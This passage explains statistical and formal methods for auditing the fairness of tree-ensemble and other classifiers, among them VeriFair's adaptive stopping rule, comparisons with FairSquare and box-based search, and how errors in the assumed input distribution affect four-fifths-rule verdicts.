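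Making the margin of error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many applicants, but lowering the chance of exceeding a given margin from 5% to $10^{-10}$ raises the number only from 18,400 to about 119,000.

The inequality assumes that the analyst chooses $n$ in advance. Checking the estimate repeatedly and stopping once the answer looks clear increases the chance of error. With two checks at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 10%. But choosing $n$ in advance is hard, because the right $n$ depends on how close the measure is to the required value, which the analyst doesn't yet know.

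### VeriFair's stopping rule

VeriFair gets around this with an adaptive concentration inequality, an error bound that remains valid even if the data determine when sampling stops. Bastani and colleagues use

$$\varepsilon(\delta,n) = \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac35 \ln\!\big(\log_{1.1} n + 1\big) + \tfrac59 \ln(24/\delta)}{n}}.$$

An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence now takes about 62,900 applicants, 3.4 times as many as with a fixed sample size.

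To test whether $p_a/p_b \ge 1-c$ with a chance of error of at most $\Delta$, VeriFair repeats four steps:

1. Draw one more member of each group, run the model on both, and update the estimates $\hat p_a$ and $\hat p_b$.
2. Compute $\varepsilon = \varepsilon(\Delta/2, n)$, which applies to each of the two rates.
3. Convert it into an error for the ratio:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\hat p_b} + \frac{\varepsilon\,(\hat p_a + \varepsilon)}{\hat p_b\,(\hat p_b - \varepsilon)}.$$

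4. Return "fair" if $\hat p_a/\hat p_b - \varepsilon_{\text{ratio}}$ is at least $1-c$, and "unfair" if $\hat p_a/\hat p_b + \varepsilon_{\text{ratio}}$ is below $1-c$. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The conversion in step 3 is valid only once $\hat p_b$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, so VeriFair can't reach a verdict before then.

In the loan ensemble, the selection rate is 0.70 for race code 2 and 1.00 for codes 3–4. With $\Delta = 10^{-10}$ and estimates that match the true rates, VeriFair would need about 5,700 applicants per group to establish that the ratio is below 0.8. Comparing code 2 with codes 0–1, where the ratio is 0.82, would take about 152,000 per group. If the ratio were exactly 0.8, VeriFair would almost certainly never stop. Bastani and colleagues prove that it stops with probability 1 for any other ratio, provided that $p_b$ is not zero.

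They also ran into this problem in practice. One of their models satisfied its requirement for values of $c$ above roughly 0.41. VeriFair took 84 hours at $c = 0.40$ and had not finished after 96 hours at $c = 0.41$, even with a more lenient $\Delta$ of $10^{-5}$. At $c = 0.15$, far from the critical value, it took five minutes.

That model was a neural network that decides whether a sketch shows a dog. Two other networks generated the sketches, and the three networks had about 16 million parameters in total. The requirement was equal opportunity between people drawing in the United States and people drawing elsewhere. With $\Delta = 10^{-10}$ and $c = 0.15$, VeriFair took 697 seconds according to the paper's introduction, or 606 seconds and 28,000 samples according to its results section.

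VeriFair accepts any requirement that combines expected values using arithmetic and logic. For example, Bastani and colleagues tested whether a decision tree would treat women about as well as men if the women's years of education followed the men's distribution. The test took 2.5 seconds for the largest tree in FairSquare's benchmark.

Later work has developed other tests that an auditor can stop at any time. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) reviews tests based on betting, in which the auditor stakes imaginary money against the claim that a model is fair. Large winnings are very unlikely if the claim is true, so they count as evidence against it.

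### VeriFair and FairSquare on decision trees

Bastani and colleagues ran VeriFair and FairSquare on the 39 problems in FairSquare's benchmark, with $\Delta = 10^{-10}$ and a limit of 900 seconds. VeriFair was faster on 30 problems, including all 12 that the researchers identified as the largest, and finished every problem within 200 seconds. FairSquare timed out on four. The verdicts matched on every problem that both tools finished.

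The decision trees are closest to the subject here. Each entry below gives VeriFair's running time in seconds, followed by FairSquare's.

| Tree | Independent features | Bayesian network | Network with age condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT4 | 21.2 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 3.5 | 1.4 / 5.8 |
| DT14 | 120.4 / 4.1 | 156.0 / 21.8 | 190.1 / timeout |
| DT16 | 17.3 / 5.6 | 2.4 / 15.3 | 3.1 / 35.4 |
| DT16, modified | 3.1 / 6.4 | 24.4 / 27.7 | 24.0 / 60.0 |
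| DT44 | 33.3 / 19.5 | 17.5 / 353.2 | 22.1 / timeout |

FairSquare was faster on five of these fifteen problems. Four of the five had independent features, which make the probability of a box easiest to compute. FairSquare's developers had reported times of 131 and 484 seconds for the searches that timed out here, so running time evidently depends on the setup.

FairSquare takes longer as the tree grows and the population model becomes more complex, while VeriFair's time depends mainly on how hard it is to reach a verdict. VeriFair needed 5 to 13 times as many samples for DT14 as for the much larger DT44, probably because DT14's ratio is closer to the required 0.85.

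Much of VeriFair's running time came from Python. When Bastani and colleagues rewrote two of the problems in C++, the time for DT14 fell from 120.4 to 0.40 seconds with independent features, and from 190.1 to 0.58 seconds with the age condition. At that speed, VeriFair is faster than FairSquare even on the problem where it had been slowest relative to FairSquare. Compiling the models would not speed up FairSquare, because it translates them into formulas.

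### Audits of real records

An analyst with a population model can generate as many members of a group as the calculation needs, while an audit of real records is limited to the people in the file. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that researchers usually report fairness measures as single numbers, although these are noisy estimates from finite samples.

For very small groups, no result can be conclusive. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates the smallest share of refusals that would show that a model disadvantages a group of a given size. A simple binomial test illustrates the limit. If a model refuses 80% of all applicants, it would refuse all 13 members of a fairly treated group about 5.5% of the time, so even 13 refusals out of 13 are not significant at the usual 5% level. Fourteen out of 14 would be significant,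 with a probability of 4.4%.

Verdicts close to the pass mark can also change with the numerical settings used to run the model. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports fairness audits of fixed models under different numerical settings, with 0.05 as the largest acceptable gap between groups. Of the 60 pass-or-fail verdicts, 17 had a sampling interval that contained 0.05. Six of those 17 changed with the numerical settings, and none of the other 43 did. The verdicts share records, so they are not 60 independent trials. Still, an interval that contains the pass mark is a good reason to report the audit as undecided.

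Choosing queries carefully can help when each one is slow or costs money. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) compares several ways to choose them for language models. One is to favour inputs near the decision boundary, which can speed up the estimate but also bias the selection. Tree ensembles are so fast that an auditor who can run one directly has little to gain from these methods.

### Rare flips and small denominators

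BoxQTE found that changing the applicant's age could reverse the decision for 0.04% of the input space on the German credit data. In a random sample of 1,000 inputs, the chance of seeing no such flip at all is

$$(1-0.0004)^{1000} \approx 0.67.$$

Two out of three analysts would therefore find no flips. They could correctly conclude that the flip rate is probably below 0.3%, the usual 95% upper limit after 1,000 inputs without a flip, but they would be wrong to report a rate of zero.

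Themis, the sampling tool by Galhotra and colleagues, can make this mistake. After a minimum number of samples, it stops once the margin $z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/r}$ is small enough, where $r$ is the number of samples and $z$ depends on the confidence level. If the first samples contain no flips, $\hat p$ and the margin are both zero, so Themis stops and reports a flip rate of zero with apparent certainty. Bastani and colleagues also criticise its statistics for being only approximate and not correcting for repeated checks.

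A million inputs would be enough. About 400 of them would flip, and an ordinary 95% interval would run from roughly 0.036% to 0.044%. Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice here because its margin for a million inputs is 0.14 percentage points, more than three times the flip rate. That margin is wide enough to cover the random variation of a rate near one half, but rare events vary much less. An exact binomial interval is narrower for rare events and still has guaranteed coverage.

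Checking a million inputs is feasible because the flip rate without a tolerance needs no search. For each input, the analyst runs the model once for every possible value of the protected attribute and checks whether any decision differs. With 80 possible ages, a million inputs require 80 million runs, or at most 12 billion threshold tests for an ensemble of 50 trees of depth 3. Compiled code on several processor cores can finish this in well under a few minutes.

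Zhao and colleagues used Themis only to generate examples of flips and did not make this comparison. In an hour, Themis found 12 examples for age on the credit data. If Themis drew inputs uniformly, dividing the number of examples by the exact flip rate suggests that it tried about 25,000 to 30,000 inputs per hour for age on three datasets and 112,000 to 115,000 for gender on two. Lower figures would be expected for age, since each input requires more runs of the model. But the rate for age is still only about eight inputs per second, which is extremely slow for trees of this size, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well sampling could do.

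Sampling becomes impractical when flips are much rarer than in this credit model. Estimating a flip rate $q$ to within 10% of its value takes about $384/q$ inputs, which is roughly a million for this model and 384 billion for a flip rate of one in a billion. Sampling also cannot prove that a flip rate is exactly zero, whereas BoxQTE proved this for gender on the census data.

Ratios with a small denominator cause a similar problem. Suppose a model selects $p_a = 0.5\%$ of one group and $p_b = 1\%$ of another. The ratio of 0.5 is far below four-fifths. A ratio is below four-fifths when $p_a - 0.8\,p_b$ is negative, and here that difference is only −0.003. If the estimates match the true rates, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 790,000 applicants per group to establish at 95% confidence that the difference is negative. A normal approximation, which accounts for the small variance, requires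 only about 4,800. The choice of confidence interval therefore matters far more here than the speed of the model.

### Searching for a neighbour

With a tolerance on income and age, the analyst has to find out whether anyone within that tolerance of each sampled applicant gets the opposite decision. Trying every race code is no longer enough, because income and age can also vary.

The loan ensemble approves the 45-year-old with an income of 650 and race code 3. With tolerances of 100 for income and 10 for age, the only neighbours it refuses have race code 2, an income from 550 to below 600, and an age from 50 to 55. If the analyst picks neighbours at random, with income and age uniform within the tolerance and each of the other four race codes equally likely, each of these three conditions holds for a quarter of the neighbours, so only 1 in 64 is refused. A hundred random neighbours would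 all be approved about 21% of the time.

Finding a refused neighbour proves that the applicant is a counterexample, but a failed search doesn't rule out that such a neighbour exists. The estimated share of counterexamples is therefore too low on average, however many applicants the analyst samples. The search gets harder with more features. If a neighbour were refused only when ten features each fell in a particular quarter of their range, about one neighbour in a million would be refused.

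### What boxes require

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble, while the work of sampling grows only in proportion to the number of tests needed to run the model on one input. Running 500 trees of depth 6 takes about 20 times as many tests as running the 50 trees of depth 3 in BoxQTE's experiments.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents PV, a tool that cuts the input space into boxes and bounds the neural network's output on each. On the problems from FairSquare's benchmark that both tools solved, PV's median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. However, PV's running time grows quickly with the number of inputs. On the paper's own income benchmark, it finished in under half an hour with seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

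Boetius and colleagues also compared their bounds with those of ε-ProVe, a tool whose upper bounds hold with 99.9% confidence. In 13 of 36 cases, PV reached a tighter bound in less time, even though its bounds are certain. ε-ProVe itself searches for regions, so this result does not show that boxes beat plain sampling. For three networks that steer aircraft away from collisions, PV took up to an hour to bound the rate of unsafe outputs to within an interval less than 0.7 percentage points wide. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 310,000 random inputs give a 99.9% confidence interval 0.7 percentage points wide. These networks have only 300 hidden neurons, so they could process that many inputs in seconds.

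Box methods also need the probability of each box, while sampling needs only random draws, which are easy to generate even for correlated Gaussians. Bastani and colleagues point out that VeriFair can run on real applicants as they arrive, without a population model, although an unfair model would then be in use until VeriFair detected the problem.

A box method needs access to the trees, which a lender may want to keep secret. Sampling does not, but the auditor has to trust that the answers come from the model the lender uses. The results of either method describe only the version audited, and the lender may replace the model afterward. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study which replacements would preserve the audited parity difference. The number of samples they need depends on the complexity of the class of permitted replacements, so the simple Hoeffding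 figure no longer applies.

Unlike an estimated rate, boxes show the regions where the model treats people differently. Learning these regions from queries alone is harder than estimating a rate. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that the number of queries needed to learn functions that compare a model's treatment of different groups grows with the complexity of those functions, even if the auditor chooses every query.

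### Sampling applicants and checking their neighbours exactly

Replacing the random neighbour search with an exact check removes the problem with that search. For each sampled applicant $x$ and each alternative value of the protected attribute, the permitted neighbours form a small box, and a verifier can determine whether the ensemble makes the opposite decision anywhere in it. The share of sampled applicants with such a neighbour is an unbiased estimate of the share of counterexamples. With 18,400 applicants, the estimate is again within 0.01 of the true share at 95% confidence. If the measure has a confidence threshold $\kappa$, the analyst samples only applicants whose decisions have confidence above $\kappa$.

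Ranzato and colleagues already run a check of this kind on every record in a test set. If the records are drawn from the input distribution, their percentage becomes an estimate for the whole distribution. When a category is encoded as several yes-or-no features, their verifier, Silva, needs an extra rule that exactly one of those features is 1. In their example, a white person's record has "white" set to 1 and "black" set to 0. A plain box around it also contains the impossible record with both set to 0, for which the two trees output different labels, so without the rule Silva would wrongly report unfairness.

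At the speed the extended version of VoTE reached on its forest of 25 trees, 18,400 of these checks would take about 12 seconds. Checks with larger tolerances would take longer. If the verifier runs out of time on 1% of the applicants, the analyst can count them as fair to get one end of the interval and as unfair to get the other, which widens the interval by 0.01.

### Settling large boxes and sampling the rest

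Boxes and samples can also divide the input space between them. Let $u = U_a - L_a$ be the share of group $a$ that an unfinished search has left unsettled, and let $r$ be the approval rate within that share. Then

$$p_a = L_a + u\,r.$$

$L_a$ and $u$ are exact, so only $r$ needs an estimate, and an error of $\varepsilon$ in $r$ changes $p_a$ by only $u\varepsilon$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples needed for a total error of $\varepsilon$ falls to

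$$n \ge u^2\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the loan ensemble, the first two boxes settle 70% of every group, so $u = 0.30$ and $u^2 = 0.09$. About 1,660 samples from the remaining 30% can therefore replace 18,400 from the whole group. The simplest way to get them is to draw members of the group and discard those in settled boxes. This takes about 5,500 draws, but the model has to run on only 1,660 of them. The estimate also always stays within the guaranteed range of 0.70 to 1.00.

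Hoeffding's inequality somewhat overstates the benefit of boxes because it assumes the largest possible variance both with and without them. For race codes 0–1, the model approves 85% of the group and half of its unsettled part. The variance per sample is $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$ without boxes and $0.3^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0225$ with them. The analyst therefore needs about 18% as many samples with boxes as without them for the same precision, rather than the 9% that Hoeffding's inequality gives.

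Program analysts have used this combination for years. Luo, Filieri and Zhou (2020), in *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis*, describe qCoral, a tool that estimates how often a program reaches a given event, such as a safety alarm. It finds inner boxes, where the event always occurs, and outer boxes, where it may or may not occur. It adds up the probabilities of the inner boxes exactly and samples each outer box separately. If $O_i$ is an outer box and $v_i$ the variance of the estimate inside it, the total variance is

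$$\sum_i \Pr[O_i]^2\, v_i.$$

Small outer boxes therefore contribute very little uncertainty. Luo and colleagues warn that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and that the method cannot handle most correlated distributions because it needs the probability of each box. Their alternative for such cases is importance sampling, which draws more often from the region of interest and gives those draws less weight to compensate. It is particularly useful for rare events.

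For a tree ensemble, how many samples a box search saves depends on how quickly the first boxes reduce $u$. If a search on a large ensemble has settled only 5% of a group, the analyst still needs 90% of the samples required without a search, so the search was hardly worth running.

### Which method suits which question

| Question | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What are the selection rates, to within about a percentage point? | Random sampling | About 18,400 applicants per rate, for an ensemble of any size |
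| Does the ratio clearly meet or miss four-fifths? | VeriFair | Stops early when the answer is clear |
| Is the ratio almost exactly at the threshold? | Complete list of boxes, if short enough | Sampling may never stop |
| Can an outsider verify the result without trusting the auditor's tool? | Boxes with bounds | The settled boxes serve as a certificate |
| How often does changing the protected attribute alone change the decision? | Sampling, trying every value | Needs no neighbour search; works unless flips are extremely rare |
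| Does changing it ever change the decision? | SMT solver or BoxQTE | Only a proof can establish a rate of zero |
| How common are flips if other features may also vary slightly? | Sampling with an exact neighbour check | A random search misses neighbours |
| Where in the input space do the flips occur? | BoxQTE | Returns the regions as well as their total size |
| What if a box search stalls after settling most of a group? | Sampling the unsettled part | The error shrinks in proportion to $u$ |
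| What if the owner won't disclose the trees? | Random sampling | Needs only the model's decisions |

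## What happens when the assumed input distribution is wrong

A box calculation is exact only for the input distribution it uses. Albarghouthi and colleagues make this explicit by writing each fairness requirement as a triple: a precondition on the inputs, the decision program, and a postcondition on the results. The population model is the precondition, so a proof of fairness applies only to a population that matches it.

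In the hiring example, the whole disparity comes from the 5 places that the population model adds to minority applicants' college rank. Without this adjustment, both groups would have the same distribution of ranks and experience, and the ratio of selection rates would be 1 instead of about 0.48. Changing the population model also changed FairSquare's verdict on three of its four original decision trees.

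The loan ensemble is just as sensitive to the assumed distribution. With incomes spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 in every group, it approves 85% of applicants with race codes 0–1 and 70% of those with code 2, a ratio of about 0.82. Suppose instead that 10% of applicants with codes 0–1 earn below 300 and 80% of those with code 2 earn below 600, while half of the people at every income are still aged 50 or over. The boxes and their decisions stay the same, but the ensemble refuses $0.5 \times 0.10 = 5\%$ of the first group and $0.5 \times 0.80 = 40\%$ of the second. The selection rates are then 0.95 and 0.60, and the ratio falls to 0.63.

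### How far a selection rate can move

The total variation distance, used earlier to compare two groups, can also compare the true distribution with the assumed one. It is the largest difference in the probability of any one set of inputs, and the approved boxes together form such a set. If the true distribution within each group is at most $\eta$ away from the assumed one, each selection rate is therefore off by at most $\eta$. The parity difference is off by at most $2\eta$, because the two errors can point in opposite directions. If $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the calculated rates and $p_b > \eta$, the true ratio lies between

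$$\frac{p_a-\eta}{p_b+\eta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p_a+\eta}{p_b-\eta}.$$

In the reweighted loan example, 20% of each group has crossed an income threshold. If nothing else has changed, $\eta = 0.2$. Each selection rate moved by only 0.10, because half the people who crossed are under 50 and get the loan at any income. The parity difference rose by 0.20, from 0.15 to 0.35. This increase is half the largest possible change.

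When applicants react to the model, a group's selection rate can change by as much as its input distribution does. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab et al., 2022) studies how well group fairness carries over to an unknown distribution within a set distance, and lists such adaptation among the causes of shift. Suppose that 5% of applicants with race code 2 are over 50, earn just under 600, and find a way to report 600. The group's distribution moves by 0.05, and its selection rate rises by 0.05 because the model now approves all of these people instead of refusing them.

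A certificate tighter than these limits gives false precision if $\eta$ is all that the auditor knows about the error. Suppose a search on the original loan example has found each selection rate to within 0.001, so that the parity difference is between 0.148 and 0.152. If the auditor knows only that the population model is accurate to within $\eta = 0.03$, the difference among real applicants could be anywhere from 0.088 to 0.212. Searching for longer would barely help, since even with 1% of a group unsettled, settling it would narrow the interval for that group's selection rate only from 0.07 to 0.06 wide.

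A four-fifths verdict is safe only if $\eta$ is below the limit derived earlier for the unsettled share of a search. That limit is about 0.056 when race code 2 is compared with codes 3–4, but only 0.011 for the comparison with codes 0–1, and few population models are likely to be that accurate.

It's better to measure $\eta$ over the boxes than over individual inputs. If real incomes are whole numbers and the population model uses a continuous density, the total variation distance is 1, because the set of whole numbers has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other. The bound is then useless, even if both distributions give almost the same probability to every box. Since the decision depends only on the box, the smaller quantity

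$$\eta_{\text{box}} = \tfrac12 \sum_B |P(B) - Q(B)|$$

is enough.

An auditor who knows what kind of error to expect can also use the positions of the boxes to bound its effect. Suppose the assumed distribution is wrong only because each recorded income may be off by up to 10. In the group with race code 2, this can change the decision only for people aged 50 or over with incomes within 10 of the threshold at 600. About 0.5% of the group falls in that range on each side of the threshold, so the selection rate stays between 0.695 and 0.705.

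### Distributions fitted to data

Population models usually come from data, and small groups provide the least data. In the hiring example from Bastani and colleagues, women's years of experience have mean 10 and standard deviation 5. If that mean came from the records of 25 women, its standard error would be one year, and two standard errors either way would give a range of 8 to 12 years.

| Women's mean experience | Women's selection rate | Ratio to men's rate |
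|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 73.2% | 0.75 |
| 9 years | 79.3% | 0.81 |
| 10 years | 84.5% | 0.86 |
| 11 years | 88.8% | 0.91 |
| 12 years | 92.1% | 0.94 |

The exact calculation gives 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the data are compatible with a ratio that fails it. With 2,500 women, the two-standard-error range would be only 0.85 to 0.87.

Random sampling from the fitted model has the same problem. Simulating a million women would give a selection rate of 84.5% with a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, but that margin only covers the error in estimating the fitted model's selection rate. If the true mean is 8 years, the true selection rate is 73.2%, and simulating more women won't bring the estimate closer to it.

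Running the classifier on the 25 real women avoids the fitted model. The resulting estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and its confidence interval shows this uncertainty. If experience is normally distributed and the other parameters are correct, the fitted model gives a steadier estimate, because an error of one year in the mean shifts the selection rate by only about 5 points. If experience is not normally distributed, part of the fitted model's error remains however many records there are, while the error from counting real decisions keeps shrinking, provided that the records are a random sample of the people the classifier will assess.

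The list of boxes doesn't depend on the input distribution, so an analyst can resample the records with replacement, refit the population model, and recompute only the probability of each box. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the selection rate varies because of limited data. It doesn't reveal errors in the model's assumed form, so it's worth trying a few other forms as well.

Estimating $\eta_{\text{box}}$ directly from records works only for small ensembles. If the observed share of records in each of $k$ boxes serves as its probability, the expected distance from the true distribution is at most

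$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}$$

for $n$ records. For the six combinations of income and age in the loan example and 400 applicants, this is about 0.056. For the eight-tree housing ensemble, with 385,214 boxes and 20,600 rows, the formula gives more than 2, which is no information at all because the distance can't exceed 1. The share of approved records is much easier to estimate than the whole distribution, and Hoeffding's inequality limits its error regardless of the number of boxes.

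### The case against uniform inputs, and for them

BoxQTE uses the uniform distribution instead of a fitted one, so inputs that never occur count as much as any others.

This can matter even in the loan example, where ages run from 0 to 100. If we leave out children under 18, who could never get a loan, the share of the age range that is at least 50 rises from 50% to 61%, and the flip rate rises from 0.30 to 0.37. The selection rates become 0.82 for codes 0–1 and 0.63 for code 2. Their ratio falls to 0.78, so these two groups no longer pass the four-fifths rule.

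Impossible combinations of values are harder to remove than impossible values. Suppose the ensemble also used years of education, from 0 to 20. If nobody starts school before the age of five, 15% of the combinations of age and education are impossible, although each value is possible on its own.

The problem gets worse with more features. The census data have 13, so if every real person were in the lower half of every feature's range, the whole population would occupy one part in 8,192 of the input space. A flip rate of about 0.012% could then include everyone, while a rate of 99.9% could include no one. Real data aren't this extreme, but random inputs also greatly exaggerated the problem in the forest that Calzavara and colleagues tested.

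A map of all the counterexamples is still useful when the assumed distribution is wrong. Zhao and colleagues argue that it helps developers diagnose and reduce bias, while a single counterexample gives little insight into how and where a model is unfair. The map also covers people missing from the data. For example, a lender's file contains only people who applied, so it may have few older applicants, or none from a region where the lender is about to open.

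The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, indicates roughly how common such people are. The total probability of the boxes without records is approximately the number of boxes with exactly one record, divided by the total number of records. If 300 of 1,000 applicants are alone in their boxes, about 30% of new applicants will land in boxes that have probability zero in the file, so ignoring empty boxes would be a serious mistake.

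This is a strong argument for searching the whole input space, but it doesn't justify giving every part of it equal weight. An auditor can find flips across the whole space and then report their probability under several distributions, including the uniform one. But when a solver proves that no counterexample exists, as BoxQTE did for gender on the census data, the flip rate is zero under every distribution over the same feature ranges.

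### Searching only among realistic inputs

Another response is to keep the search away from unrealistic inputs. Varshney and colleagues do this in SViM, the sensitivity tool that *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* cites for finding pairs close to the data. Their example is a model that recognises handwritten digits. One pair of images that changed the model's answer from 3 to 8 consisted of meaningless blobs, so it doesn't reveal a weakness that matters. A second pair does, because both images looked like a 3 and changing 20 pixels was enough to get the answer 8.

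SViM has two ways to favour realistic pairs. One gives each input a score based on how common its feature values are:

$$\pi(x) = \prod_{f} \frac{n_f(x_f)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, and $n_f(x_f)$ counts those whose value of feature $f$ lies between the same two neighbouring thresholds as $x_f$. SViM searches for the pair with the highest product $\pi(x)\,\pi(x')$ by maximising its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum that a linear optimiser can handle.

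The score treats features as independent. Suppose half the people in a dataset are 25 with 3 years of experience, and the other half are 60 with 35 years. A 25-year-old with 35 years of experience then scores $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, the same as the people in the dataset. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the score works less well when features depend strongly on each other.

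Their other method handles such cases by looking for "cavities", boxes that contain no records, such as "age below 30 and experience at least 20 years" in this file. An SMT solver finds cavities whose edges lie on the trees' thresholds. It starts with conditions on a single feature and then combines more, up to a limit the user sets. The search for a pair must avoid every cavity.

Either method could supply probabilities for a box calculation. The score is the probability of a grid cell when the features are independent, so computing it separately for each group and adding it up over the approved cells would give that group's selection rate. Cavities could be given probability zero, and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one.

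Excluding cavities, the regions that contain no records, is risky when computing selection rates. A region that holds 0.5% of the population has about a 5% chance of containing none of 600 records. The solver picks regions because they are empty, and it may pick many, which together could hold far more than 0.5% of the population. Excluding them does little harm when the goal is to find one convincing example of unfairness, but a selection rate would leave out real people. This would probably affect small groups most, because they have the fewest records.

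### Certificates for every nearby distribution

Instead of trying to get the distribution exactly right, one can prove a result for all distributions within a set distance. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, introduced certificates of this kind for a model's predictions. They measure distance with the Hellinger distance $H$, which for distributions over a finite number of cells is defined by

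$$H(P,Q)^2 = 1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}.$$

The Hellinger distance $H$ ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no inputs. The total variation distance is at most $\sqrt2\,H$.

The certificate of Kang and colleagues is an upper limit on the model's expected loss, such as its error rate, on any "fair" distribution within distance $\rho$ of the training distribution. A distribution is fair in this sense if each true label is equally common in every group, for example if the same share of each group would repay a loan. They argue that a model that does badly on such a distribution has probably learned the bias of its training data.

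The simpler version of the certificate lets only the sizes of the subpopulations change, where a subpopulation consists of people with the same group $s$ and label $y$. Let $p_{s,y}$ be its share of the training distribution and $E_{s,y}$ the model's average loss on it. In a fair distribution, label and group are independent, so each share is a product $k_s r_y$ of a group share and a label share. The certificate is the solution of

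$$\max_{k,\,r}\ \sum_{s,y} k_s r_y E_{s,y} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,y}\sqrt{p_{s,y}\,k_s r_y} \ \ge\ 1-\rho^2,$$

where the group shares and the label shares are non-negative and each add up to 1. This is a convex problem with one variable per group and one per label, so standard software solves it quickly. The more general version also allows the features within each subpopulation to change. It additionally needs the variance of the loss on each subpopulation and an upper limit on the loss, and its bound is looser.

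Kang and colleagues tested the certificates on small neural networks and six datasets, including census incomes, reoffending and German credit. They compared each bound with the losses on 30,000 randomly generated fair distributions. The bound was usually close to the highest of these losses when only the subpopulation sizes changed, and less close when the features could change too.

The result also implies that if the error rate on every subpopulation of a fair distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, the demographic parity difference on that distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. This bound does not cover nearby distributions in which one group repays more often than another, which are often the ones a lender faces. If the training data are so uneven that no fair distribution lies within $\rho$, there is no certificate.

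Box probabilities can provide the numbers these certificates need. For the loan example, the boxes and the repayment rates assumed earlier give the following error rates, where an error is refusing someone who would repay or approving someone who wouldn't.

| Group | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Race 0–1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Race 2 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

If the two groups are equally large, the overall error rate is 29.5%. Solving the problem above with $\rho = 0.1$ gives a certificate of about 35.6%. In the worst case, the share of people who would repay falls from 75% to 62%, while the group sizes hardly change. The box search need not finish, because an upper bound on each $E_{s,y}$ still gives a valid certificate. Kang and colleagues use upper confidence limits the same way when they estimate the losses from a finite sample.

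On a poster about the same work, Kang and colleagues add that the framework can handle other losses and can bound differences in risk between groups. For selection rates, there is also a simpler route that needs neither labels nor equal repayment rates. If a group's calculated selection rate is $p$ and its true distribution is within Hellinger distance $\rho$ of the assumed one, the true rate $q$ must satisfy

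$$\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)} \ \ge\ 1-\rho^2.$$

This follows from the definition of $H$, because merging all the approved boxes into one cell and all the refused boxes into another can't increase the distance. The limits can also be reached by scaling the probabilities of the approved and refused boxes up or down.

With $\rho = 0.1$, the selection rate of 0.70 for race code 2 could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.82, and the rate of 0.85 for codes 0–1 anywhere from 0.74 to 0.94. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.11, so the certificate can't establish whether these two groups satisfy the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. With $\rho = 0.01$, the ratio would be between about 0.80 and 0.85, which is still close to the threshold.
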